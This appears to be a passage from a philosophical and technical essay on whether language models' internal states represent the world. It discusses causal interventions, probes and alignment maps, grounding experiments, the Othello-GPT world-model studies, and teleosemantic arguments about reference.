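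Suppose a network follows the algorithm except on one pair of different faces, which puts it in the state it normally enters for identical faces. It then gives the wrong answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard find it natural to say that the network misrepresents those two faces as the same, and that this explains the mistake.

But they also point out that a second algorithm fits this network perfectly. It is identical to the first, except that its variable means "the same, or this particular pair". On that reading, the network doesn't misrepresent the faces. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, and swaps can't solve it, because the algorithm with the exception built in fits their results better. To say that the network misrepresents the faces, we need a reason to prefer the algorithm that fits less well. The paper suggests two: the simpler algorithm may predict new cases better, or a larger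 system may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it. The second reason depends on more than the network's present workings.

The argument also assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content. That is reasonable for a child who can see the faces, but a language model's inputs are tokens, and part of the dispute is whether those tokens are about anything outside the text.

### Linking words to a scene

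Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, used ablation to study how a model connects words with their surroundings. They trained small transformers from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts include notes about the scene, for example that a child takes a book from its mother. They gave every word two separate tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so before training the "book" in a note was no more related to the spoken "book" than to the spoken "horse".

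For each of 100 nouns, they measured the model's surprisal at the spoken word:

surprisal = −log P(word | context)

In one test, the note says that a child asked for a new book and the speech begins "I love this". The test measured the difference between the surprisal of "book" here and its surprisal when the note mentioned one of the other 99 nouns. In the transformers, this difference grew throughout training. At first, it was largest for words whose two tokens often appeared close together in the training data, but how often they did so explained less of the difference as training went on. LSTMs, an older type of network, showed almost no difference.

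The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. They called a head an aggregate head if at least 30% of its measured influence on the loss ran from the noun in the note to the position just before the spoken noun. They set the outputs of these heads to zero and, for comparison, did the same to equal numbers of random heads in the same layers.

| Training steps | Aggregate heads, on average | Surprisal, intact | Aggregate heads zeroed | Random heads zeroed |
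|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.3 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 6.7 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

If the logarithms are natural, the last row means that ablation cut the typical probability of the correct word from about 0.8% to 0.4%. Both figures are low, but many words can follow "I love this". The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the model uses this particular route from the note to the word.

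"Grounding" here means that a matching item in the context makes the word easier to predict, through a mechanism that researchers can find and break. But the notes are text that transcribers wrote, so the heads connect tokens with other tokens. Wu and colleagues say that one can view this part of the work as a study of how models bind symbols to each other, which is relational grounding in Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms.

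A second experiment replaced the notes with photographs. A vision network trained only on images turned each photograph into activations, which the language model received. For the mismatched cases, an image generator painted over the relevant object. After 300,000 training steps, zeroing about 13 aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while zeroing random heads raised it to 7.87.

A photograph depends on what was in front of the camera, so this environment provides more than additional text. The paper argues that such a mechanism meets Harnad's requirement for a causal link between symbols and things. However, the ablation broke the link between the vision network's activations and the word, not the link between those activations and the book. The original question of reference therefore remains open for the activations, since they may or may not refer to the book.

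### Pointers in a story

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used swaps to find out what information a state carries as well as where it is. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container without knowing what the other is doing. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in the cup, and "unknown" when asked what she believes is in the bottle. It was right 95.7% of the time, and the researchers studied only the stories it got right.

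The researchers hypothesized that the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. To answer a question, it would use the labels of the character and container to find the label of the right drink, then use that label to fetch the drink's name. They call this kind of retrieval a lookback and compare it to a pointer in a computer program, which holds the location of a value instead of the value itself.

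To test this, they wrote a second story with new drinks and the order reversed, so Carla fills her cup first, with tea. They took the activation at the last token of this story's prompt and put it into the original run, one layer at a time. If the activation contains the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contains only a pointer to the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is wrong for both prompts.

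Swaps at layers between 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer" almost every time, and swaps after layer 56 made it answer "tea". So the model seems to follow the pointer somewhere between layers 52 and 56. The pointer took up only 20 of the activation's 8,192 dimensions, and the drink's name took up 33. These results come from 80 pairs of stories, but the evidence is strong because the "beer" answers are hard to explain without a pointer.

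A further experiment added a sentence about whether one character could see the other. Swapping the activations of that sentence changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the later tokens did so only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when the researchers swapped both. They infer that the model keeps two copies of the same label, one at the added sentence and one at the later tokens, and can't retrieve the information unless the copies match. They couldn't establish exactly what information it retrieves in this case.

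In these stories, characters either know what is in a container or have no information about it, so the experiments don't test how the model handles false beliefs. They do show how precisely swaps can identify a state's role. The pointer stands for "the first drink in the story", even though Bob, Carla and the beer don't exist.

### Alignment maps that fit anything

Swaps along a direction, or in a rotated activation, depend on a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that solves it.

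The main assumptions are that each layer's activation still identifies the input exactly, that every possible output can be produced from some activation at each layer, and that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm. The map can then do computation that is wrongly credited to the network, as an overly powerful probe can. It works out from the activation which input the network received, then computes what the algorithm's variables would be for that input. After a swap, it picks an activation that makes the remaining layers produce the output the algorithm predicts.

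Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". With a flexible map, an algorithm for this task perfectly matched models with random weights, even though those models couldn't do the task.

One reply is to require the map to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on names absent from its training data, accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but deny that every such match is an explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs, and a map that has memorized its training cases can't do that. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task.

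Linear maps leave much less room for spurious results, but they can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives an example with an extra neuron that has no effect on the network's behaviour. Swapping values along a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that carries grammatical number can make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is plural.

The same trick works on the i+j+k network. Define S as the value of the i+j unit, and R as the total unit's value minus S. For (1, 2, 3), S and R are both 3. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Now swap S and convert back to the original units:

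i+j unit = S = 9

total unit = S + R = 9 + 3 = 12

The output is 12, as the two-step algorithm predicts, and the prediction will hold for every pair of inputs. The map is linear and works on new cases, yet the i+j unit has no influence on the output. The prediction holds because the conversion copied the i+j unit's value into the total unit. Changing the i+j unit alone shows that it has no influence, because the output stays the same. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, agreement under matched interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is represented.

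### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple geometrical example to show how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural activations for some category fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods, including distributed alignment search, produce activations that differ from natural ones. Some published steering experiments multiply a feature by as much as 15.

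An unnatural activation is harmless if the later layers ignore how it differs from ordinary ones. But it may trigger a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, and that pathway could change the output just as the researcher predicted.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off during interventions showed which interventions relied on them. In a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes came mostly through the planted pathways when those pathways worked by pushing neurons outside their normal activity. The search looks for whatever changes the output as required, and the planted pathways did so more easily than the model's own mechanism.

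Checking how close the new activation is to natural ones failed as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, successes that relied on planted pathways were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the other successes. Liu and Chen got better results with a test that holds later neurons within their normal range for the same output, then measures how much of the effect disappears. The test worked less well when the planted pathways used unusual combinations of neurons that were each within their normal range.

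How often this happens in ordinary models matters more for published results. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons being outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one setting, where the researchers had barred the search from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. So the problem seems rare in most of these models when the method is free to find the real mechanism, though the test would miss many cases involving unusual combinations of activations. Grant and colleagues suggest penalizing unnatural activations while training the alignment map. In a model with 7 billion weights, this brought the activations closer to natural ones without reducing the interventions' accuracy.

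The lookback experiments are less open to this objection than steering is. Their main swaps replaced a whole activation with one the model had produced for a similar story, and the model then gave the specific answer the hypothesis had predicted.

### The same role with different facts

Interventions can sometimes separate correlated facts that probes can't, such as latitude and climate. Suppose that putting Oslo's value into Nairobi's activation changed what a model wrote about the length of the day in June but not what it wrote about temperature. The model would then be using the value as a latitude rather than as a description of climate. Landau and Keren argue more generally that what a representation does depends on the parts of the system that use it as well as on what causes it.

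Interventions on a network alone cannot reveal what its values are about, because they start and end inside the system. Suppose two shops use identical copies of the two-step network. One enters the numbers of apples in three crates, and the other enters the numbers of coins in three tills. For the input (2, 3, 4), the S unit holds 5 in both copies, and any ablation, push or swap has the same effect in both. Yet if someone miscounts the apples, only the first shop's network is wrong about apples. The difference lies in where the inputs come from and what the shops use the outputs for.

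## A worked case: the model trained on Othello moves

Othello is a board game for two players, Black and White, on a grid of 64 squares. The game starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must enclose at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The enclosed discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

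In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on records of Othello games and looked for a representation of the board in its activations. Other researchers have since tested this network, Othello-GPT, and close relatives of it with probes, baselines, interventions and new learning tasks. Researchers can therefore compare these methods on one kind of system, where they can always work out the true board.

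### Training on moves alone

A game record lists, in order, the squares where the players placed their discs. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. The records leave out the colours and the flips, and nothing in the input indicates that C5 is next to D5. The network has eight layers, 512 numbers in each activation and about 25 million weights, which start at random values. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones, so it had to learn which moves are legal rather than which are good.

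At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, White's disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can then play at C4, C6 or E6. If the disc on D5 had stayed white, the legal moves would have been B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. A network that did not track the flip would give probability to three illegal moves (B5, D3 and F5) and miss a legal one (C6).

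The best forecast here gives each legal move a probability of one third. The loss function compares the forecast with the next square in the record. It never compares any internal state with the board, which does not appear in the data. Training therefore rewards tracking the flip on D5 only because the flip changes which moves can follow.

The trained network's top prediction on new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

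### Finding and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network misclassified about 25%.

To test whether the network uses the board state that the probe reads, researchers adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then took the network's most probable moves, as many as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted each illegal move among them and each missing legal move as an error. Half of the tests used boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have learned a response to them during training.

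The weak results of the linear probes turned out to depend on the choice of labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, classified each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares. To see why the labels matter so much, write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

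colour = owner × turn

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe adds up weighted numbers, so it cannot compute this product, but a nonlinear probe can.

Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board by adding a fixed vector to the activation at each layer.

| Edit | Errors with no edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Nonlinear probe, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
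| Added vector, disc changes owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Added vector, disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The edits are strong evidence that the network uses its internal representation of the board, because each edit implies a specific set of moves and the network's predictions almost always match that set. The linear version also removes much of the worry that a flexible probe, rather than the network, computes the board. The edits may still work partly by creating unnatural activations, especially for boards that legal play can't reach.

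The board appears in other networks too. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested other language models and found further evidence that they can learn the board from moves.

### What disc placement already predicts

A record of the moves reveals a lot about the board even if flips are ignored. Garg measured how much by training predictors on three increasingly detailed descriptions of the moves, none of which accounted for flips.

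| Description of the moves | Floor, black/white/empty | Floor, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Also how recent and how near the latest moves are | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Also who placed a disc there, and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Each score is the share of squares that a predictor gets right. Calling every square empty would score 0.46. The last description gives the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, so the gap between its score and the maximum measures what a network can gain by tracking flips. The maximum is 1 because the moves determine the board.

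Garg's linear black/white probe scored 0.74, below the floor of 0.80, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear mine/theirs probe scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of the headroom, which shows that the activations contain the effect of the flips in a simple form.

Garg's nonlinear black/white probe scored 0.89, which is 45% of the way from the floor to a perfect score. This probably underestimates what the activations contain, since Garg used fewer training positions than the original studies. The best probe in the original work was right on 98.3% of squares, about nine tenths of the way to a perfect score if the same floor applies.

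### From the board to the next move

The network seems to use many specialized detectors to predict the next move from the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's value from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one late layer, the questions explained more than 70% of the variation for each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Some of these neurons respond when a particular diagonal makes a move legal.

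Singh and colleagues then set the neurons for one such pattern to zero. For moves outside the central 16 squares, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The tenfold difference suggests that the neurons do what the questions describe. But the move usually kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

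The network may not need the whole board late in the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that a simpler method may work by then, because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills. Yet editing the network's internal board after move 30 still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may combine several methods, or make a rough forecast first and refine it using the board.

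### Different boards, same legal moves

A network could represent the board and still not use that representation when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tested for this with an "inductive bias probe", which, unlike the probes above, does not use activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalize from limited data in one way rather than another.

The researchers assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random. They fine-tuned a network on a small set of game records with these labels, then looked at its labels for other records. They repeated this with many random assignments. There is no correct label for a board outside the fine-tuning data, but a network that extrapolates from the board should give the same label to two records that lead to the same board. It should also often give different labels to different boards. The two scores are

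respecting the board = P(same label | same board)

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with random initial weights, fine-tuned on the same labels, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello therefore did not improve the first score and made the second worse. In each of the other four types of network the researchers tested, it improved the first score but lowered the second.

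Networks were more likely to wrongly give two different boards the same label if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. They conclude that the networks recover enough of the board to work out which moves can come next.

This result is compatible with the success of linear probes, which test what information the network's activations contain, because the inductive bias probe tests what information the network relies on when fine-tuned on a small amount of data. The random labels may also be a harsh test, since boards that differ in only a few squares probably have similar activations, and a network might reasonably give them the same label.

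### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

The same paper applied the method to physics. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of the positions of planets and their suns. Its predictions of later positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers compare this to Johannes Kepler, who could predict orbits long before Isaac Newton explained them through a general law of force.

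The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet. They used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions followed. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search instead returned

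F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

and it returned a different formula for each of four other samples. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun depends very little on the planet's own mass. The network may therefore be unable to infer that mass from the positions, although the force depends on it. But this can't explain the whole failure, since three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could calculate from the positions.

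### Squares that don't affect the next move

A disc that does not affect the current legal moves may still matter later. Rofin and colleagues used this to explain why networks favour the information that determines legal moves. They call a disc useful if changing its owner would change the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise. Linear probes read useful discs more accurately than useless ones at every layer, and the gap widened in later layers.

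They then measured how much each part of the training signal contributed to the directions the probes read. Direct learning comes from the next forecast, pre-caching from later forecasts, and circuit sharing from using the same weights at other positions. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes zero is not reliable evidence of a contribution.

| Part of the training signal | Useful discs | Useless discs |
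|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Useless discs get no reliable direct signal. The network still learns them through circuit sharing and pre-caching, and circuit sharing seems to contribute more. This makes sense because a square that is irrelevant in one position matters in many others, and the network processes every position with the same weights. The total signal is weaker than for useful discs, which would explain why a network can represent the whole board and still be least accurate about the parts that don't affect the next move.

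The evidence comes from one training run of a six-layer network on about five million games, and Rofin and colleagues measured the contributions only for the 16 central squares at every fourth move. Othello-GPT is larger and was trained on more data, so the balance between the routes may differ there. The finding still counts against the idea that networks track only legal moves, because probes recover discs that are useless for working out those moves better than chance would.

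### Which board the state follows

A list of moves determines a board only if the rules are fixed. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) introduces variants of Othello to study what happens when the rules vary. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in an enclosed line change colour. If a move encloses three discs, all three flip in ordinary Othello, but in NoMidFlip the middle one doesn't, so the same list of moves leads to two different boards.

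Researchers trained a network on equal numbers of unlabelled games from both variants. While the moves so far are legal in both, the best forecast of the next move is an average of the two variants' forecasts, weighted by how probable each variant is, as with the two coins.

The network represented the board with almost the same directions in both games, and a direction found with one game worked nearly as well for editing the network's representation of the board in the other. The directions differed most for squares where the two games often disagree. From the fifth layer onwards, a probe could read how likely each game was.

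Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the games to a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers. Using records that were legal in both games, they measured how the network divided probability among next moves that only one game allows. Normally, 48% of it went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the components in one direction raised this share to 68%, and pushing them in the other lowered it to 1%. The network therefore seems to represent boards the same way for both games and use a separate mechanism to select the rules.

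Another variant, DelFlank, removes enclosed discs from the board and has different rules about where players may move. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19 to still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves, and at most about one after twelve. When they gave a network trained on both games a longer record that was legal in both, a probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate, but a probe for the DelFlank board was only about 67% accurate.

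If two people had played DelFlank and produced such a record, the network would mostly represent a different board from the one in front of them. That board would still be the more likely one, since almost every training record of this kind came from ordinary Othello. The network's internal state follows the board that the record and the training data make likely, which matches the board in play only while the players use the rules that the training data make likely.

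A record that breaks the rules raises a related problem, because no legal game leads to it. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied how often Othello-GPT produces such records and whether its activations reveal the violation. They had it generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, and 885 of the games contained only legal moves. That is roughly one illegal move in 500. Li and colleagues reported a lower rate, 0.01%, but they counted only the model's most probable move.

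Cao and colleagues also replaced one legal move in a record with an illegal one. Given one legal and one illegal move, a linear probe on the activation at each move ranked the illegal one as more suspicious 94% of the time. It could also distinguish moves on occupied squares, moves that enclose nothing, and moves that only the other player could make, though less reliably.

A simpler detector, which needs no examples of illegal moves, measures how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. It ranked pairs correctly 68% of the time, and about 75% of the time when it used features from one kind of sparse autoencoder. The activations therefore carry information about whether a move is legal, although the network had seen only legal games. These results don't show that the network uses this information. Some violations are also detectable without a representation of the board, since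 a move on an occupied square repeats an earlier token.

These results depend heavily on the training data. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games by expert players. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and nonlinear probes were wrong on at least 9.4% of squares. Cao and colleagues describe a later test by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in which such a network allowed a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games became invalid. Expert games cover only a small part of what the rules allow and leave out many of the unusual positions found in twenty million random games.

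### Why Othello is the easiest case

Othello-GPT shows that a network can learn to track and use a complicated fact even when nothing in training compares its internal states with that fact. It meets Harding's criteria of information and use. Editing its internal states also comes close to showing misrepresentation. If the state for D5 is changed, the network predicts moves that would be legal with a different disc there, some of which are illegal on the actual board. Naturally occurring errors would be better evidence, and one could look for them by checking whether the network's own illegal moves would be legal on the board its activations encode.

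Even here, it is uncertain exactly what the network's internal states represent. The probing and editing results fit well with the view that they represent the board, but the network is more accurate about discs that affect the next move, and further training recovers the legal moves better than the whole position. A researcher could treat the less accurate squares as errors about the board or as a sign that the states represent something narrower.

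With ordinary text, researchers rarely have a complete list of the facts that a model's internal state might track, and they have no exact rules for how the output should change after they edit that state. Ordinary text also contains mistakes and lies. But every record in Othello-GPT's training data correctly describes a legal game, so a network that tracks what the records imply also tracks the board.

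The recorded moves and the rules also fully determine the state of the board. A program generated the games without a physical board, and anyone who knows the rules can replay a record to find out whether D5 is black. Othello-GPT's success therefore cannot show that training on text connects a model's internal state to something beyond the text. Oslo's latitude, by contrast, does not follow from any set of sentences about Oslo, some of which may be wrong.

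## What the state was selected to carry

The two shops' adding networks are identical, so no intervention on them can reveal that one counts apples and the other coins. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain such differences by history. On these theories, a state is about whatever evolution, learning or training selected it to carry information about. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* dates the programme to the mid-1980s, when Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published its founding works. They wanted to explain how a purely physical system can represent the world as a matter of objective fact, without an interpreter.

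### The frog and the fly

Most teleosemanticists define a thing's function by past selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function. A damaged heart keeps this function even when it can no longer pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that teleosemanticists treat misrepresentation as a related kind of failure.

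Fred Dretske worked this out for states that carry information. He said that a state indicates a fact if the fact obtains and, under suitable background conditions,

P(fact | state) = 1

A state that occurs without a fact doesn't indicate that fact, so indication can't be wrong. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" no longer indicates how much fuel is in the tank, but it still has the function of indicating it. When the tank is empty, the gauge therefore misrepresents it as full.

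In the standard example from biology, cells in a frog's eye fire when a fly crosses its view, and the frog's tongue strikes. The same cells fire if someone rolls a metal pellet past. If a state were about everything that causes it, the firing would mean "fly or pellet" and the frog would never be wrong, which is Fodor's disjunction problem. Teleosemanticists answer that frogs have these cells because firing at flies helped their ancestors eat. Firing at pellets fed none of them, so it doesn't help explain why frogs have the cells, and it counts as an error. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, denies that teleosemantics applies to language models but agrees that cases like this one make the theory persuasive.

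A narrower version of the problem remains, because nearly every small, dark, moving thing in the frog's habitat was a fly, and nearly every fly was food. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects for size, because colour makes no difference to which balls fall. By the same test, evolution selected the frog's cells for finding food, since a fly's dark colour did not nourish the frog. Millikan drew roughly this conclusion. Karen Neander, another leading teleosemanticist, held that the cells represent something small, dark and moving, because that is what they can respond to.

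### Producers and consumers of a signal

Millikan distinguished the producer of a signal from its consumer, which is whatever responds to it. She and Neander disagree partly because she focuses on the consumer and Neander focuses on the producer. David Papineau, in his chapter *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the consumer's role with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys respond to a leopard alarm by running into trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up, and to a snake alarm by looking down. On his account, the listeners' behaviour determines what a call means. A leopard alarm is true when running into a tree is a good way to survive, and false when the caller has mistaken an antelope for a leopard.

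In the frog, the eye is the producer, and the tongue and stomach are the consumers. Neander's answer depends on what the eye can detect, while Millikan's depends on what the stomach needs.

In a language model, the layers before an activation produce it and the layers after it consume it. The producers of the latitude state respond to words such as "Oslo". Its consumers use it to compute probabilities for the next word, and their immediate success depends on whether the right word gets a high probability. It is less clear that anything in a language model needs a real city in the way the frog's stomach needs a real fly, and most of the dispute about teleosemantics and language models is about this question.

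### An argument for language models

In the 2026 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states of language models meet the teleosemantic conditions for reference. In outline:

1. An internal state refers to something in the world if it has a suitable causal connection to that thing, through which it carries information about it, and if selection kept the state because it carries that information.
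2. Some internal states of language models carry information about the world, through text that people wrote.
3. Training kept some of these states because they carry that information.
4. So some internal states of language models refer to things in the world.

Premise 1 is teleosemantics, which some philosophers reject even for animals. Mann (2021) discusses an objection associated with Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that basic minds target things without representing them. On their view, selection may explain why the frog's strike is directed at flies, but it doesn't give the frog a state that could be true or false. If they are right, the argument fails for language models, but teleosemantics also fails for frogs, so the objection isn't specific to networks.

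For premise 2, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people write about the world after dealing with it, so the world shapes what they write. Even the order of words can reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". This connection to the world is indirect, but so are many of the connections humans have. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they heard or read about it from others. In a later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that language models differ substantially from animals because they depend completely on such intermediaries.

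*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that an appeal to history can make reference look too thin, as if it were only a causal chain from a model's output back through the training data to someone's use of a word, and from there to an object. This worry would be serious if a causal chain were enough for reference, but it isn't. A photocopier's drum is causally connected to uranium while it copies a page about uranium, and nobody thinks the drum refers to uranium. The selection history in premise 3 therefore has to distinguish reference from mere causal connection.

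Cojocariu objects that this is the wrong kind of connection. The frog's cells stop responding when the fly leaves, but a model can enter a state associated with fire when no fire is present. Fires are only among the distant causes of its weights. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon use "outside" to mean a deadly vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

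The Mars case shows that a model's information can go out of date, and that nothing ensures that the model will detect this. But outdated information is still about something. A 1900 map of Berlin can be wrong about the city's current streets only because it is a map of Berlin. Cojocariu's distinction matters more for how far to trust a model than for whether its states refer, unless a state can refer only to something present. That requirement is too strict, because people can think about ancient Rome.

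### Whether training is selection

Evolution produces many variants, and some leave more descendants than others. Training changes the weights of a single network step by step, without producing competing variants. It might therefore seem too unlike selection to give a state a function.

But teleosemanticists have never limited functions to those that evolution produced. Papineau appealed to learning, and Dretske to conditioning, in which rewards strengthen a response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson counts a process as selection when some items outlast others because of their effects, even if none reproduces. Training arguably meets this standard, since connections between units grow or shrink according to how they affect the loss. Beckmann and Queloz agree that training is selection through learning, and even Cojocariu grants that selection takes place,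 though he asks what training selects for.

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer by distinguishing proximate from ultimate functions. The proximate function of a language model is to predict the next token. An ultimate function is a broader goal, such as describing the world accurately, that the model achieves by predicting tokens. They offer two ways training could establish functions that involve the world.

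Fine-tuning for accuracy is the more direct way. Suppose judges see pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one. A common method, direct preference optimization, then minimizes

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(new₁ / old₁) − log(new₂ / old₂) ] )

Here old₁ and new₁ are the probabilities of the preferred answer before and after fine-tuning, and old₂ and new₂ are those of the rejected answer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour. If both answers start at 0.2 and β is 1, the initial loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer then rises to 0.3 and the rejected answer falls to 0.1, the expression in square brackets is log 3 and the loss falls to 0.29.

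Activations that help the model tell the true answer from the false one reduce this loss, so fine-tuning strengthens them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these activations acquire the function of carrying information about the relevant facts. Even an unreliable model that sometimes invents facts can have states with this function, just as a frog that often misses its prey can have cells for finding food. They think judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness can establish similar functions, since whether advice helps someone depends on more than its wording.

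Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about prediction alone. There are far more ways to allude to facts than facts, so a model has less to learn if it tracks the facts. Suppose there are 1,000 cities and 500 kinds of passage in which a city's latitude matters. A model could learn a separate association for each of the 500,000 combinations, or it could learn 1,000 latitudes and 500 ways to use a latitude, for a total of 1,500. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the pressure to learn less can give states functions that involve the world, but probably only in limited domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose internal board state improves its predictions of legal moves.

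### What prediction selects for

Williams argues that next-token prediction trains a model only to continue text in statistically likely ways, because the probability of words given earlier words drives the changes to the weights. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes on teleosemantic grounds that the states of a model trained only on prediction represent co-occurrence statistics, which are facts about which words appear together.

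A causal chain makes the reasoning clear:

latitude of Oslo → what people observe and believe → what they write → changes to the weights

Once the text is fixed, the latitude makes no further difference to training.

But this reasoning would also change what the frog's state is about. A fly helps the frog survive by supplying nutrients, and once those are in its blood, their source doesn't matter. Few people would conclude that the cells in the frog's eye represent its blood chemistry. Selection always acts through a chain of causes, so showing that a later link was enough for selection doesn't show that the state is about that link.

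Dretske proposed a way to choose among the links. He discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere pull them down, away from oxygen-rich water that would kill them. Because the magnet is their only guide, it's hard to say whether its direction represents magnetic north or safe water. But if an animal can recognize the same thing by sight, sound and smell, and can learn new signs of it, then the thing itself covers all the occasions on which the animal's internal state was useful, while no fixed list of signs does.

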